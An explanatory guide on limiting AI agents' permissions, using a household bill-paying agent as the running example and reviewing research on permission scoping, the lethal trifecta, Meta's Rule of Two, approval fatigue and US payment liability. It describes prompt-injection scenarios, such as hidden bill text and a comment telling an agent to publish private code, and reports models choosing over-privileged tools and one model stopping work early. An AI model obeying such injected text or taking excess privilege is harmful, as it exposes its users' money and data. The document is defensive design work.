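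Platforms can give operators a reason to identify their agents by offering declared agents useful access with narrow limits. GitHub comes closest to this, because an operator who sets up a machine account or an app gets better controls than one who shares a password. Railway has also moved in this direction. In its current guide for agents, Railway tells them to choose the narrowest token that does the job. Customers who connect an agent through OAuth can select the projects it can reach, and Railway offers separate access levels for viewers, members and administrators. After a customer disconnects an agent, a token it already holds may keep working for up to an hour.

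The household can look for a shop that sells printer ink and accepts agents, and let the agent pay with its own card. If only Amazon stocks the right cartridge, the agent can find the model number in the printer's manual, and the operator can place the order.

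## Fitting permissions to each task

The household's agent now has a mailbox for bills, a card that can draw on $400 and a token for the parents' association website. Each of these is fairly narrow, but the agent holds all of them all the time, so it can edit the website while paying the gas bill and spend money while correcting the date of the summer fair. An attacker who gets a hostile instruction to the agent during either job can misuse both the card and the token.

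Company roles have the same problem, since they carry the permissions for a whole job, most of which go unused in any one task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a vendor's analysis of several cloud services in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. Add-ons can make the problem worse. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 skills, packages that people install to teach an agent a job, and found that 6,590 of them, nearly one in ten, could take actions beyond the user's task.

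Companies let staff hold more permissions than each task needs because nobody has time to reissue a clerk's permissions for every invoice. But an agent's task usually arrives as text, so a program could read it, work out which permissions it needs, and issue only those before the agent starts.

### Computing permissions from the request

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tests a system of this kind for companies. It has three layers, and the agent gets a permission only if all three allow it. If the household used it, the request "Pay this month's gas bill" would go through these steps:

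1. **Role ceiling.** The operator has already listed everything the agent may ever do, such as reading bills, sending email, paying by card and editing the website. The system discards anything that isn't on the list.
2. **Task classifier.** A small language model reads the request and estimates how likely the task is to need each permission. It should keep reading bills and paying by card, and drop the website. In the setting that Noyan recommends, the riskiest permissions need a score of at least 0.8, and the least risky need only 0.4.
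3. **Policy prohibitions.** Fixed rules remove one permission from any pair that the organisation doesn't want together, because some permissions are more dangerous in combination.

The agent then receives credentials for whatever is left. It would have no website token during this task, so hidden text in the gas bill could not make it use one.

One of Noyan's rules prohibits an agent from contacting outside websites if it can also read uploaded files. The household's agent does both whenever it reads a bill and pays it on the supplier's site, so the operator would have to exempt the agent's most common job from it.

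Noyan tested the system on requests to an imaginary company with six departments. A language model wrote 600 requests and labelled each with the permissions it needed, from a list of 15. An independent expert's labels closely matched the model's. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100. Each high-risk permission counts as 3 points, each medium-risk one as 2 and each low-risk one as 1, for a total of 31. The table shows how many points each arrangement removed from an agent that started with all 15 permissions.

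| Layers in use | Points removed per task, out of 31 | Share removed | Tasks that lost a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role ceiling | 8.65 | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 26.11 | 84.2% | 21% |
| Ceiling and classifier | 26.15 | 84.4% | 23% |
| All three | 26.15 | 84.4% | 23% |

An agent with only its department's permissions is a fairer baseline than one with all 15, which is easy to improve on. The classifier removed 78.3% of the department's permissions, measured in points. With the ceiling and the classifier in place, the average task kept permissions worth 4.85 points, of which only about half a point was unnecessary.

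The share removed also includes permissions withheld by mistake from tasks that needed them, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The last column matters just as much. It shows that nearly a quarter of legitimate tasks would have failed or needed someone to step in.

Before the test, Noyan set two conditions for using the system to block tasks in a real company. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a permission they needed, and the classifier's average precision, the share of its grants that were correct, had to be at least 0.90. No version met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model that worked from six examples, failed to grant a needed permission in only 11% of tasks in its standard setting, but its precision was 0.84.

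### What each layer contributes

The prohibitions made no difference in the main test, because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. Noyan then removed the classifier to see whether the prohibitions would help if an attacker got around it. Without it, the prohibitions cut the permissions of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6% and left those of the other three unchanged. They also blocked 6% of legitimate tasks in Engineering, 22% in Security and 31% in Data and Analytics.

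Nearly all of this disruption came from checking too early. The rules were applied to all of a department's permissions, but 56 of the 57 blocked tasks didn't need both permissions in the forbidden pair. Noyan suggests checking only when an agent that has used one permission tries to use the other, but hasn't tested this.

The role ceiling also added little to the classifier in the test, removing another 0.2% and breaking two more tasks, but every request in the test was honest. Noyan accepts that the classifier will grant too much if an attacker can influence the task description. The ceiling would still limit the agent's permissions in that case, because it doesn't depend on the wording. The household runs little risk of such an attack when the operator types the request, but much more if the agent starts work whenever an email arrives, because a stranger's words then become part of the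 task.

These early results come from one independent researcher's preprint, which hasn't been peer reviewed. The test also used the same six departments the classifier trained on, so the classifier may do worse in a company it hasn't seen, let alone in a household.

A better classifier might not help much, because some of the permissions are too broad. Three permissions, for reading databases, email and internal documents, accounted for 58% of the unnecessary grants. "Read the database" covers both a price list and a payroll, so even a perfect classifier would have to grant access to both or neither. PocketOS had a similar problem when it couldn't get a token limited to managing domains.

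### A price on privilege

In Noyan's system, the agent cannot influence its permissions. Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, which is meant to make the agent consider privilege when it plans and give it a reason to choose a less powerful tool. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more, within limits that its owner sets. Each minute it holds the extra permissions uses up part of a budget that refills over time. A separate program, the issuer, tracks the budget and hands out the credentials.

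The price of the borrowed permissions is:

```
cost per minute = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)
```

- *w* is the power of each borrowed permission. Reading might count as 1, writing as 3, and administration, such as changing who has access, as 9.
- *h* is a surcharge for repeated requests. It starts at 1, rises during a burst and falls again afterwards.
- *s* rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. It equals 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of the combination that the agent has already held since the session began.

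The main forbidden combination is untrusted text, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change something. An agent that has had one of these pays 1.5 times the basic price, and an agent that has had two pays 3 times. The issuer never grants the third to an agent that has had the other two.

In the proposal's worked example, a coding agent repairs software in a public repository. It can already read public comments, which count as untrusted text, so *s* is 1.5 and the charge for reading the code is 1.5 units a minute. Borrowing write permission as well gives the agent a way to publish information, which raises *s* to 3 and the charge to 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. The agent is charged 240 units if it holds both permissions for 20 minutes, but 93, including a small surcharge for asking twice, if it reads for six minutes, writes for six minutes and then returns both.

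The agent later reads a public comment with a hidden instruction to collect the owner's private code and publish it. It requests access to one private repository a minute. The rate charged to its budget rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute, and after eight repositories the agent doesn't have enough left for a ninth. The issuer doesn't let it publish anything, and the owner receives a single request for 22 private repositories, though the job needed none. When the budget runs out, the agent loses access to the eight it had.

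The budget also gives the owner a firm limit, much like the limit on the household's losses:

```
extra privilege × time ≤ starting budget + refills + top-ups the owner approves
```

An agent that starts with 600 units and gets 5 more a minute can use at most 900 over an hour. The issuer enforces this even if the model ignores the prices. The budget limits how much privilege the agent holds and for how long, but an agent can leak a file in seconds. It also covers only credentials that come from the issuer, so the stray token that PocketOS's agent found wouldn't have used any units.

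The proposal is a preprint, and its example comes from a short simulation with numbers that Parkinson and colleagues chose for illustration. They did not test any models, so it was an open question whether an agent that could see a tool's price would choose a cheaper one.

### How often models choose too much power

Two other preprints come closer to an answer. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a test of 544 simulated tasks. Each task offers six tools that can all do the job, three with ordinary privileges and three with more than the task needs. For example, an agent recording an employee's new manager can use the normal personnel system or write directly to the employee database. The first attempt with an ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, so the agent must decide whether to retry, switch to another ordinary tool or use a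 more powerful one.

Six of the eleven models used a powerful tool too early in more than 30% of tasks. Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. In one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it cut the harmfulness score from 41.9% to 6.7%, but early use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at privilege worked better, cutting early use in another model, Qwen3-8B, from 64.9% to 27.0%.

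*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) then used the same tasks to test part of the elastic proposal. In some runs, each tool had a label giving its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10. In others, the model was instructed to prefer the least privilege and to retry at the same level after an error. A third set of runs combined the labels and the instructions. There was no budget, so a model could ignore the labels without penalty.

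The first four columns of figures show how often each model used a powerful tool before it had tried all the ordinary ones. The last two show how often it completed the task with ordinary tools alone.

| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both | Completed safely, no help | Completed safely, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 40.6% | 29.8% | 16.2% | 6.4% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 48.0% | 21.3% | 6.8% | 11.8% | 31.2% |
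| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 3.9% | 7.9% | 2.0% | 69.1% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

Labels about tools' privileges reduced early use of powerful tools in every model except Claude, which rarely used them early anyway. Labels about response time, which was irrelevant, had no such effect, so the models were responding to the information about privilege.

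But the labels often only delayed the use of a powerful tool. In one task, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without labels, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and moved straight to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools once and then used the same powerful one. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool, which worked. Labels alone raised this model's safe completions only from 18.8% to 21.5%.

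Part of Llama's apparent improvement came from finishing fewer tasks of any kind, because with labels it often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist. Yang and colleagues found early use of powerful tools in 55.9% of Llama's tasks, compared with 12.9% here, so the exact rates probably depend on how researchers run the test.

Newer models may behave differently, since the newest Claude model Parkinson and colleagues tested was Sonnet 4.6, though they used Sonnet 5.5 to write the labels. They also ran each condition only once. Still, the experiment supports giving an agent both labels and an instruction, since both are easy to add. It doesn't justify dropping enforcement, because Qwen3.5-397B still used a powerful tool at least once in 39.3% of tasks with both in place. The labels also have to come from someone trustworthy. When the researchers replaced 30% of the numbers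 in the labels with random ones, the labels kept most of their effect, which suggests that a model will follow wrong labels too.

### Progent, MiniScope and PAuth

Other researchers leave the choice of permission to software outside the agent's planning. They differ in where the permission comes from.

| System | What sets the permission | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | A language model writes rules for the current step and updates them as the task proceeds | A fixed program checks each tool call and blocks anything that no rule allows |
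| MiniScope | An optimisation program chooses among OAuth scopes according to their cost | Software outside the model limits the agent to the scopes for the task |
| PAuth | The user's own request, from which each service works out the calls it should expect | The service, which rejects calls that don't follow from the request |

*Progent* (2025) uses a language model to write the permission rules and an ordinary program to enforce them. Writing a rule for the gas bill requires some understanding of the task, but checking a payment against the rule doesn't, so the program can do it the same way every time. A payment can still be unsafe if the model writes a bad rule.

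MiniScope has to choose the smallest permission, but sometimes no single permission is smallest. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) explains that MiniScope ranks OAuth scopes by which ones include others and settles the remaining choices by cost. On Outlook, an agent helping with a letter to the gas supplier could use `Mail.ReadWrite`, which lets it delete the inbox, or `Mail.Send`, which lets it send mail. Neither scope includes the other, so the operator has to decide which risk is worse. ToolPrivBench avoids this problem because reviewers removed tasks where it was unclear which tool had more privilege.

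*Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes PAuth, which treats the request itself as permission. If the operator writes "Pay the gas company $184.00", the bank works out what payment to expect, and the permission ends once the agent has made that payment. This would be about as narrow as the Rich Authorization Request in the earlier example, but without the consent page. However, the bank must support PAuth, and the request must be precise, because one like "Sort out the bills" doesn't include a payee or amount for the bank to check.

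The systems also differ in when they set permissions. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that predicts an upper limit on permissions before the agent has read any files or tool results. Hostile text in those files can't raise the limit because it is already set. Noyan chose to set permissions at the start for the same reason. Progent keeps updating its rules, which makes them more precise but also makes them dependent on information the agent picks up as it works.

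The amount of the household's gas bill is in the bill, so a permission based only on the instruction "pay the gas bill" can't include it. If the permission is based on the bill instead, a fraudster who writes the bill can influence what the permission allows. The approval described earlier, with named payees and a monthly maximum, avoids most of this problem because the bill then supplies only an amount below the maximum.

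Permissions may also need to shrink during a task. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent whose order is waiting in a queue when the market becomes much more volatile. Shajari's system lowers the agent's trading limit and rejects the order, even though it had approved it earlier. This is another single-author preprint, and the system has been tested only with simulated trading.

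### Approval and approval fatigue

All these systems will sometimes withhold a permission that the agent needs, and the usual remedy is to ask a person. If Noyan's 23% applied to a household that gave its agent 20 tasks a week, the operator would get about five requests a week, which most people could manage.

Coding agents can ask for approval far more often. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, its coding agent by default asked before every file change and command, so users couldn't give it a long job and walk away. Users approved 93% of its requests, according to an Anthropic figure that Parkinson and colleagues cite. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

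People may have approved 93% of requests because most were reasonable, so how often they catch a bad one is a better measure of how careful they are. In one test, people caught disguised dangerous commands only 13.6% of the time, while an automatic check caught 89% of them.

That check is now the default in Claude Code on several plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says that a classifier examines each action and tries to block those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. If it blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer method or asks the user. In data from real use that Anthropic has cited, serious unintended harm occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, and people may have used the two modes for different kinds of work.

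Even so, the figures are a good reason not to rely on constant prompts, though they don't justify giving the agent more access. Auto mode checks the agent's actions but doesn't remove any of its permissions, so if the classifier misses a dangerous command, the damage depends on what the agent can access. A household that uses such a classifier still needs the $400 limit on the card.

An operator should therefore save approval for requests that would let the agent do something new. Someone who gets one request a month to add a payee may well read it. Parkinson and colleagues also suggest combining related requests, as in their 22-repository example. They would have the issuer write the explanation from its own records, because a hidden instruction could lead the agent to make a suspicious request sound routine. They haven't tested this with users.

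### What a fair test has to count

Stopping an agent from working is an easy way to make it look safe. In the tool experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never used too much privilege, but it completed only 19.9% of its tasks without help. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, got three temporary errors, and stopped to report the problem. Stopping is sensible if the alternative is to overwrite a database, but a household whose gas bill is due today would prefer the agent to try again. Claude would rank first if a test counted only excessive privilege and last if it counted only finished tasks.

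Protective measures can also have unexpected effects on task completion. Labels reduced the share of tasks that GPT-5.2 finished from 66.9% to 62.1%, but the instruction raised the share to 73.7%, probably because it told the model to retry. Researchers would have missed these effects if they had measured only how often the model chose a powerful tool.

The burden on users is harder to measure without real users. A test should record how many requests people receive, how long they spend on them and how many bad ones they approve. Noyan counts tasks that lack a permission but doesn't follow what happens when the agent asks for it. If the operator approves everything, the classifier may protect the household much less than its score suggests.

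Delay matters too. Noyan cites published timings of 0.6 to 1.0 seconds before Claude Haiku 4.5 starts to respond, and tens to several hundred milliseconds for small classifiers like the one in the test. He didn't compare the two directly, but either is fast enough for paying a bill. Waiting for a person takes much longer. In the elastic proposal's example, a request expires after 30 minutes, so an operator on a flight to Lisbon would miss it.

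The tests should also include attacks, since Noyan used only honest requests and the tool experiment produced errors but included no hostile instructions. An attacker may be able to cause trouble without gaining any permission. Under the elastic proposal, a hijacked agent could spend its whole budget on pointless requests, which would delay the household's real bills.

A household can adjust an agent's permissions by hand, even though it can't easily train a classifier or run a credential issuer. If the bank's app lets the operator freeze the agent's card, the operator can keep it frozen except on the two days a month when bills are due. On the other days, the agent can still read bills and draft letters, but nobody can spend with the card.

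## Permissions that are harmless alone and harmful together

In a company's accounts department, one clerk adds new suppliers to the payment system and another releases the payments. Accountants call this separation of duties. A clerk with only one of these permissions couldn't invent a supplier and pay it, but a clerk with both could. An auditor who checked the permissions one at a time could miss the problem, because a clerk might have a good reason to hold either of them.

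Clark and Wilson stated the principle for computer systems in 1987, in a paper that compared commercial security with military security. Armies mainly want to keep secrets from people without clearance, but businesses worry more about fraud and error in their records. In the paper's purchasing example, different people authorise the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorise the payment. Someone who did all four could pay a fictitious company for goods that never arrived, and the books would still balance. Clark and Wilson's most basic rule is that whoever creates or certifies a type of transaction may not also carry it out, though the rule fails if the people involved conspire.

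A fixed division is awkward in a small office where either clerk may be away. Under a dynamic version, both clerks can do both jobs, but the system stops whoever added a supplier from releasing a payment to that supplier. Nash and Poland, replying to Clark and Wilson, describe a dynamic policy from real business that the US government's security criteria of the time couldn't enforce by themselves. Noyan's prohibitions were rigid in the same way as a fixed division, because they blocked many tasks that needed only one permission from a forbidden pair.

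The household's agent does the work of a whole accounts department. It receives the bill, decides whether the bill is genuine, enters the payee and makes the payment.

### Two rules of thumb for agents

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) advises against giving one agent private data, content from strangers and a way to send information out. With all three, a stranger's text can lead the agent to collect the private data and send it to the stranger. An agent that reads an inbox already has the first two. The third is easy to overlook, because an agent can pass information to a website by loading an image from it or giving the user a link to click.

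Willison reports that companies usually fix such a flaw in their own products by closing the outgoing channel. But a user who connects a mail tool from one company to a browser tool from another creates a combination that neither company has reviewed. He distrusts filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. He advises users to avoid the combination.

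Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the warning to harmful actions. Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate with the outside world

A new session starts with an empty context, so the model no longer has the text it read earlier. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta wants human supervision or another reliable check. The rule is partly modelled on Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, which tells browser developers to combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

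Meta applies the rule to an imaginary email assistant and gives three ways the assistant could comply. It could read mail only from trusted senders, work without private data, or send a message only if the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft. An email assistant could do little under the second option. The third resembles the household's recipient allowlist.

An agent can also swap one property for another partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent does research on the open web, then loses the ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems. The switch has to be one-way, because any hostile text from the web stays in the agent's context.

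| | Willison's warning | Meta's rule |
|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Private data, untrusted content and an outgoing channel in one agent | All three properties in one unsupervised session |
| Harm it addresses | Theft of data | Theft of data and harmful actions |
| Ways to comply | Remove one of the three | Remove one of the three, or have a person or another reliable check approve |

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomes Meta's version because his own covers only data theft, not harm such as an agent deleting an inbox on a stranger's orders. But he objected to Meta's original diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". An agent with untrusted inputs and the power to change things can do harm even without access to private data. For instance, the household's agent could follow instructions in a stranger's email and put a false date on the school's public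 calendar.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers any sensitive system as well as private data. An agent without that property should be able to change only things that don't matter to the user's security, such as files in a sandbox. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". The reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule depend on what the operator considers sensitive. If the school calendar counts as sensitive, the agent has all three properties and needs supervision; otherwise, the rule lets it edit the calendar unsupervised.

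Neither rule would prevent the clerk's fraud. An agent that adds payees and pays them, using only files from the operator, complies with Meta's rule because it has only two of the listed properties. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't address agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. The exception for supervised agents is therefore weak, since most people in Anthropic's test approved a dangerous command.

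### Whether models have outgrown the rules

Meta intends its rule to last only until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, which looked distant in October 2025. Willison describes an experiment in which researchers from several institutions, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, adapting their attacks to each one. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most had allowed almost no successful attacks in the originally published results.

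More recent results are better. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* discusses a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models running Claude Code's auto mode. Even if the attempts were independent, a true success rate of 0.4% would produce no successes in 720 attempts about one time in twenty. Real attackers can also choose their methods after seeing the defence. Willison wants more independent confirmation and is meanwhile looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

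OpenAI made it easier to take precautions when it began offering Lockdown Mode to personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026. The mode restricts outgoing requests by fixed rules, so it doesn't depend on a model to recognise an attack. Hostile text can still distort ChatGPT's answer, but there are fewer ways for private data to leak.

### Parisel's theory of least autonomy

Willison and Meta consider one agent at a time. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, considers groups of agents and identifies two problems that a review of individual permissions can miss:

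- **Gatekeeping.** An agent has no access to sensitive data itself but can approve or enable someone else's access.
- **Composition.** What an agent can bring about depends on its own permissions and on those of other agents it can influence.

Suppose a help-desk agent can't open personnel files but can approve requests to open them. A permission review would show that it has no access to personnel data, even though it controls who does. Parisel proposes adding least autonomy to least privilege, so that a company would also ask how much authority could build up when an agent's permissions combine with those of the agents it can influence.

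To put a number on this, Parisel arranges a company's resources in a tree, like an organisation chart, and measures how far apart two actions are:

```
d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)
```

*D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at 0, a division at 1, a department at 2 and a team at 3. *F* ranges from 1 to 2 and depends on the more sensitive of the two resources. Each step down the tree divides the distance by four, while sensitivity can at most double it. Two resources in one department therefore count as closer than two in different departments, however sensitive they are.

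One agent influences another if two conditions hold. First, one can write something the other reads, or they can exchange messages. Second, the greatest distance between what the first agent can write and what the second can read must reach a threshold the company sets. If they exchange messages, the calculation includes everything both agents can do. Influence can pass along a chain, so Parisel treats each agent as also having the permissions of every agent it can reach.

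In one of Parisel's examples, a finance agent can write to the wire-transfer system and to an approval queue, but can't read anything. An engineering agent reads the queue and a confidential release manifest, and an approval in the queue unlocks that manifest. Finance and engineering are departments of the same division, so *D* is 1. Both resources are highly sensitive, with an *F* of 1.75:

```
d = 1.75 × 2^−3 = 0.21875
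```

The company's threshold is also 0.21875, so the finance agent counts as influencing the engineering agent. Each agent is well within the individual limit of 0.5, but the pair fails the test because the finance agent can both influence the engineering agent and approve its access.

Parisel's test also checks for two other patterns. In one, an agent that requests access can influence the agent that decides whether to grant it, for example by writing the evidence for that decision. In the other, a chain of influence connects two areas that the company wants to keep apart. To satisfy least autonomy, a company must have none of the three patterns, must have authorised every link between agents, and must keep each agent within its individual limit.

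The measure is better at finding dangerous links between departments than within them. Suppose one agent adds suppliers and another pays them, and both work only with the same team's records. The distance between their actions can't exceed 2 × 2^−7, or about 0.016, so at this threshold the model shows no influence between them. If the first agent can manipulate the second, the accountants' safeguard has failed unnoticed. A lower threshold would reveal the link, but probably many harmless ones too.

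Parisel also acknowledges that the measure assigns zero distance between reading a file and deleting it, ignores the order of events, and doesn't cover financial loss. The example company is invented, so nobody yet knows how often the warnings would be right in a real one. The wider problem is also unsolved. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and identified "aggregation bounds", roughly limits on what separate accesses can add up to, as one of the two main gaps in agent authorisation.

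### Two agents for one household

A household can use the idea of separation without calculating distances. It replaces its billing agent with two. The reader opens the mailbox for bills but has no card or other access to money. The payer holds the card that can draw on $400 but never reads mail. An ordinary program passes records like this from the reader to the payer:

```
payee      gas supplier
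amount     184.00
due        28 November
bill no.   40718852
```

The operator first writes a list of six payees, with payment details and a monthly maximum for each. Neither agent can edit it.

1. The reader opens the gas bill and fills in the four fields.
2. The program checks that the payee is on the list, that the month's total stays within the maximum, and that the bill number is new and contains only digits. It rejects any record with extra text.
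3. The payer pays the amount, using the payment details on the operator's list and ignoring any in the bill.

The strict format matters because the payer is also a language model, and a "notes" field would let a stranger's instructions reach it. Two clerks would have to agree to commit fraud, and either might report the other, but two agents built on the same model may both follow the same malicious instruction. The household's protection therefore comes from keeping such instructions away from the payer, and having a second agent read the same bill would add much less.

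| What goes wrong | One agent with the mail and the card | Reader and payer |
|---|---|---|
| A bill contains hidden instructions to pay a stranger | The agent may pay | The program rejects a payee who isn't on the list |
| A message claims that the gas supplier has a new account number | The agent may use the new number | The payer uses the operator's details |
| Hidden text asks for the card number | The agent may reveal it | The reader doesn't have it |
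| The reader turns $184.00 into $1,840 | The agent tries to pay it, and only the balance stops it | The program rejects an amount above the maximum |
| A real payee's bill shows a false amount | The agent may pay | The payer pays if the amount is within the maximum |

The agent that reads the family's bills shouldn't have a browser or be able to email strangers. Bills contain the family's address and account numbers, so an open outgoing channel would give the agent all three of Willison's ingredients: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. It can still email addresses on the allowlist.

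The payer still sees some outside text if it has to use a supplier's payment page. The operator can restrict it to the listed suppliers' sites, or avoid web pages if the bank allows payments to saved payees. The payer would then have so little to decide that an ordinary program could replace it, which would leave no model for hidden instructions to mislead.

### A false amount from a real payee

The last row of the table is harder to fix. Suppose the monthly maximum for gas is $250 and the correct bill is $184. If the supplier misreads the meter and charges $240, the reader copies the amount accurately, the program accepts it, and the household overpays by $56. Hidden text in the bill could also cause an overpayment by making the reader enter the wrong amount. Either way, the money goes to the gas supplier, so an outsider gains little and the household can probably get it back.

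A dishonest payee is a worse problem. A plumber on the list might charge for five hours after working three. The bill really is from the plumber, and neither agent knows how long the job took. In Clark and Wilson's purchasing example, the person who records the delivery provides this kind of information, independently of whoever sent the invoice.

The household also needs a figure from another source to check the bill against. For gas, the program could compare the amount with the bill for the same month last year and hold anything more than 20% higher for the operator. If last year's bill was $180, the limit would be $216, so the program would hold the $240 bill. There may be no earlier plumber's bill to compare, so the operator should confirm the hours before the payer gets the record. A lower maximum also reduces the possible loss, but it will stop more genuine bills in a cold winter.

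### Shared folders, mailboxes and memory

The household has deliberately connected its two agents through the record, but it can easily create other connections by accident. Surapani and colleagues distinguish between a map of who has passed authority to whom and a map of where information comes from and where it can go. Giving the agents separate credentials changes the first map, but a shared folder can still connect them on the second.

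For example, the reader may save bills in a household folder where the payer keeps its receipts. The next time the payer looks for a receipt, it may open a hostile bill. And if the payer saves a page there that shows the card number, the reader can find it.

A shared mailbox causes the same problem. If the payer checks email for suppliers' payment confirmations, it reads text from strangers while it has access to the card. The operator can check the bank's alerts instead. The payer's accounts also shouldn't use the reader's mailbox for password resets, since the reader could then take them over.

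The risk from memory is easier to miss because the harm can come much later. Many agents save notes for later sessions. If the two agents share a memory, the reader might save a false statement from a bill, and the payer might act on it three weeks later. The reader's session had no access to money, and the payer's session contained no mail, only a note that seemed to come from the household's own agent. An operator who checked each session against Meta's rule could approve both, even though a stranger's text had influenced a payment. Meta doesn't say whether saving a note counts as changing something. It is safer to assume that anything an agent writes after reading a stranger's text is as untrustworthy as that text.

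All three would count as points of contact under Parisel's model, because one agent can write where the other reads. The model also treats direct messages as two-way, even if one agent only gives orders, because the reply can contain hostile text. In the household, the payer should therefore answer the reader with a fixed code for "paid" or "refused". But the model treats a record with four checked fields the same as a folder full of documents, even though a stranger can get far more text through the folder.

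An operator can look for accidental connections by listing every place each agent can write and checking which other agents can read it. Two agents under the same user account on a laptop will usually fail this check, because each can open the other's files. The family calendar may also connect the reader to the payer, if the reader adds due dates with a description copied from the bill and the payer checks the calendar every morning. The record already contains the due date, so the payer doesn't need the calendar.

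## Who bears the loss when an agent pays wrongly

Even with two agents and a checked record, the household could overpay a dishonest plumber, and an agent with access to the main account could send $1,840 to a stranger. The operator can then try to recover the money from the payee, the bank or the agent's provider. Most people would call the bank first. In the US, a bank's duty to refund a payment depends mainly on whether the law counts it as authorised. Lawmakers wrote those rules when only another person could misuse a borrowed bank card.

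### Debit cards and bank transfers

Regulation E implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. It covers debit card purchases, bill payments and most other electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account. Under the definition in the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a transfer is unauthorised if it meets all of these conditions:

- a person other than the consumer initiated it
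- that person had no actual authority to initiate it
- the consumer received no benefit from it

A consumer who reports a stolen card or password within two business days of learning of the theft loses at most $50. After that, the limit rises to $500. Suppose a thief takes $300 on Monday and another $300 on Friday, and the consumer learns of the first theft on Monday but waits a week to call the bank. The consumer could lose $50 of Monday's $300 and all of Friday's. A consumer who ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days can lose everything the thief takes after that.

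These limits don't apply to a transfer by someone to whom the consumer "furnished" the access device (a card, code or other means of starting a transfer). Under an official comment to the regulation, if a consumer gives a card to a relative or co-worker who then exceeds the authority given, the consumer is "fully liable" until the consumer notifies the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. A consumer who lends a babysitter a debit card for a $30 pizza therefore can't recover $300 from the bank if the babysitter buys a games console.

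A bank will say the same about an agent that pays $1,840 on a bill for $184. The operator cannot easily call this a bank error either. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* list an "incorrect" transfer among the errors a bank must correct, but here the bank sent the amount it was told to send. The payment also reduced what the household will owe for gas, so the operator received some benefit. The operator would do better to ask the gas supplier for the $1,656 back.

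### Whether an agent is a "person"

An operator generally cannot avoid the furnishing exception by arguing that software is not a person, even though Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation.

If the agent is only a tool, the consumer initiated the transfer by using it. No other person was involved, so the payment can't be unauthorised under the definition. The Ninth Circuit reasoned this way when it held that users of Perplexity's shopping agent had themselves accessed Amazon, although that case concerned an anti-hacking law. If the agent's provider initiated the transfer, the provider counts as a person because it is an organisation. But the consumer gave the provider the card number, so the exception applies. Either way, the consumer bears the loss from an ordinary mistake.

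The operator has a better argument if the password was shared only so that the agent could read balances. The official comment describes a helper who had permission to make some transfers and made others, but this agent never had permission to make any. The bank can reply that the exception itself requires only that the consumer furnished the password, whatever the purpose.

A read-only token avoids this dispute. An access device must let the consumer start a transfer, so a token that can't move money probably doesn't qualify. An operator who shares only that token has a strong claim that they furnished no access device, so the usual liability limits should apply if a thief later empties the account another way.

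### Prompt injection and stolen card numbers

The law is clearer when a thief makes the transfer. The CFPB gives the example of a hacker who steals a consumer's account details from a company and uses them to send money out of the account. That transfer is unauthorised, even though the consumer willingly gave the company the details. The law also doesn't treat someone tricked into revealing a password as having furnished it. Carelessness, such as writing a PIN on the card, can't increase a consumer's liability beyond the legal limits.

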